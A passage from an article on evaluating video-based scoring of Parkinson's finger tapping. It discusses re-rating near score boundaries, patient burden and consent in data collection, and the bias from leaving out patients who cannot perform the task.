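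To measure that, researchers would need to re-rate videos on both sides of the band's lower limit. If they re-rated only videos scored 4, they would find patients who were rated too high but miss those who got a 3 and should have received a 4.

### Patients who cannot do the task

The patients whose data would add the most information often find it hardest to take part. Going twelve hours without medication can cause hours of stiffness and slow movement, and repeated recordings take up time when a patient can move well. *Representation Matters* warns that collecting data from specific groups can subject them to excessive surveillance or bypass their consent. Researchers can reduce the burden by first using a learning curve to check whether more patients would help, and by improving the tracking and ratings of videos they already have.

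Some patients can't produce a usable recording. Leaving them out makes the severe band look milder than it is, because only those who can still perform the task remain. Averaging and reweighting can't recover the missing data. For finger tapping, however, a patient who can't do the test because of the disease scores 4, so once a clinician confirms the reason, no model is needed to predict the score. If studies reported how many people could not complete the task, and why, readers could judge how much of the severe band the published error covers.
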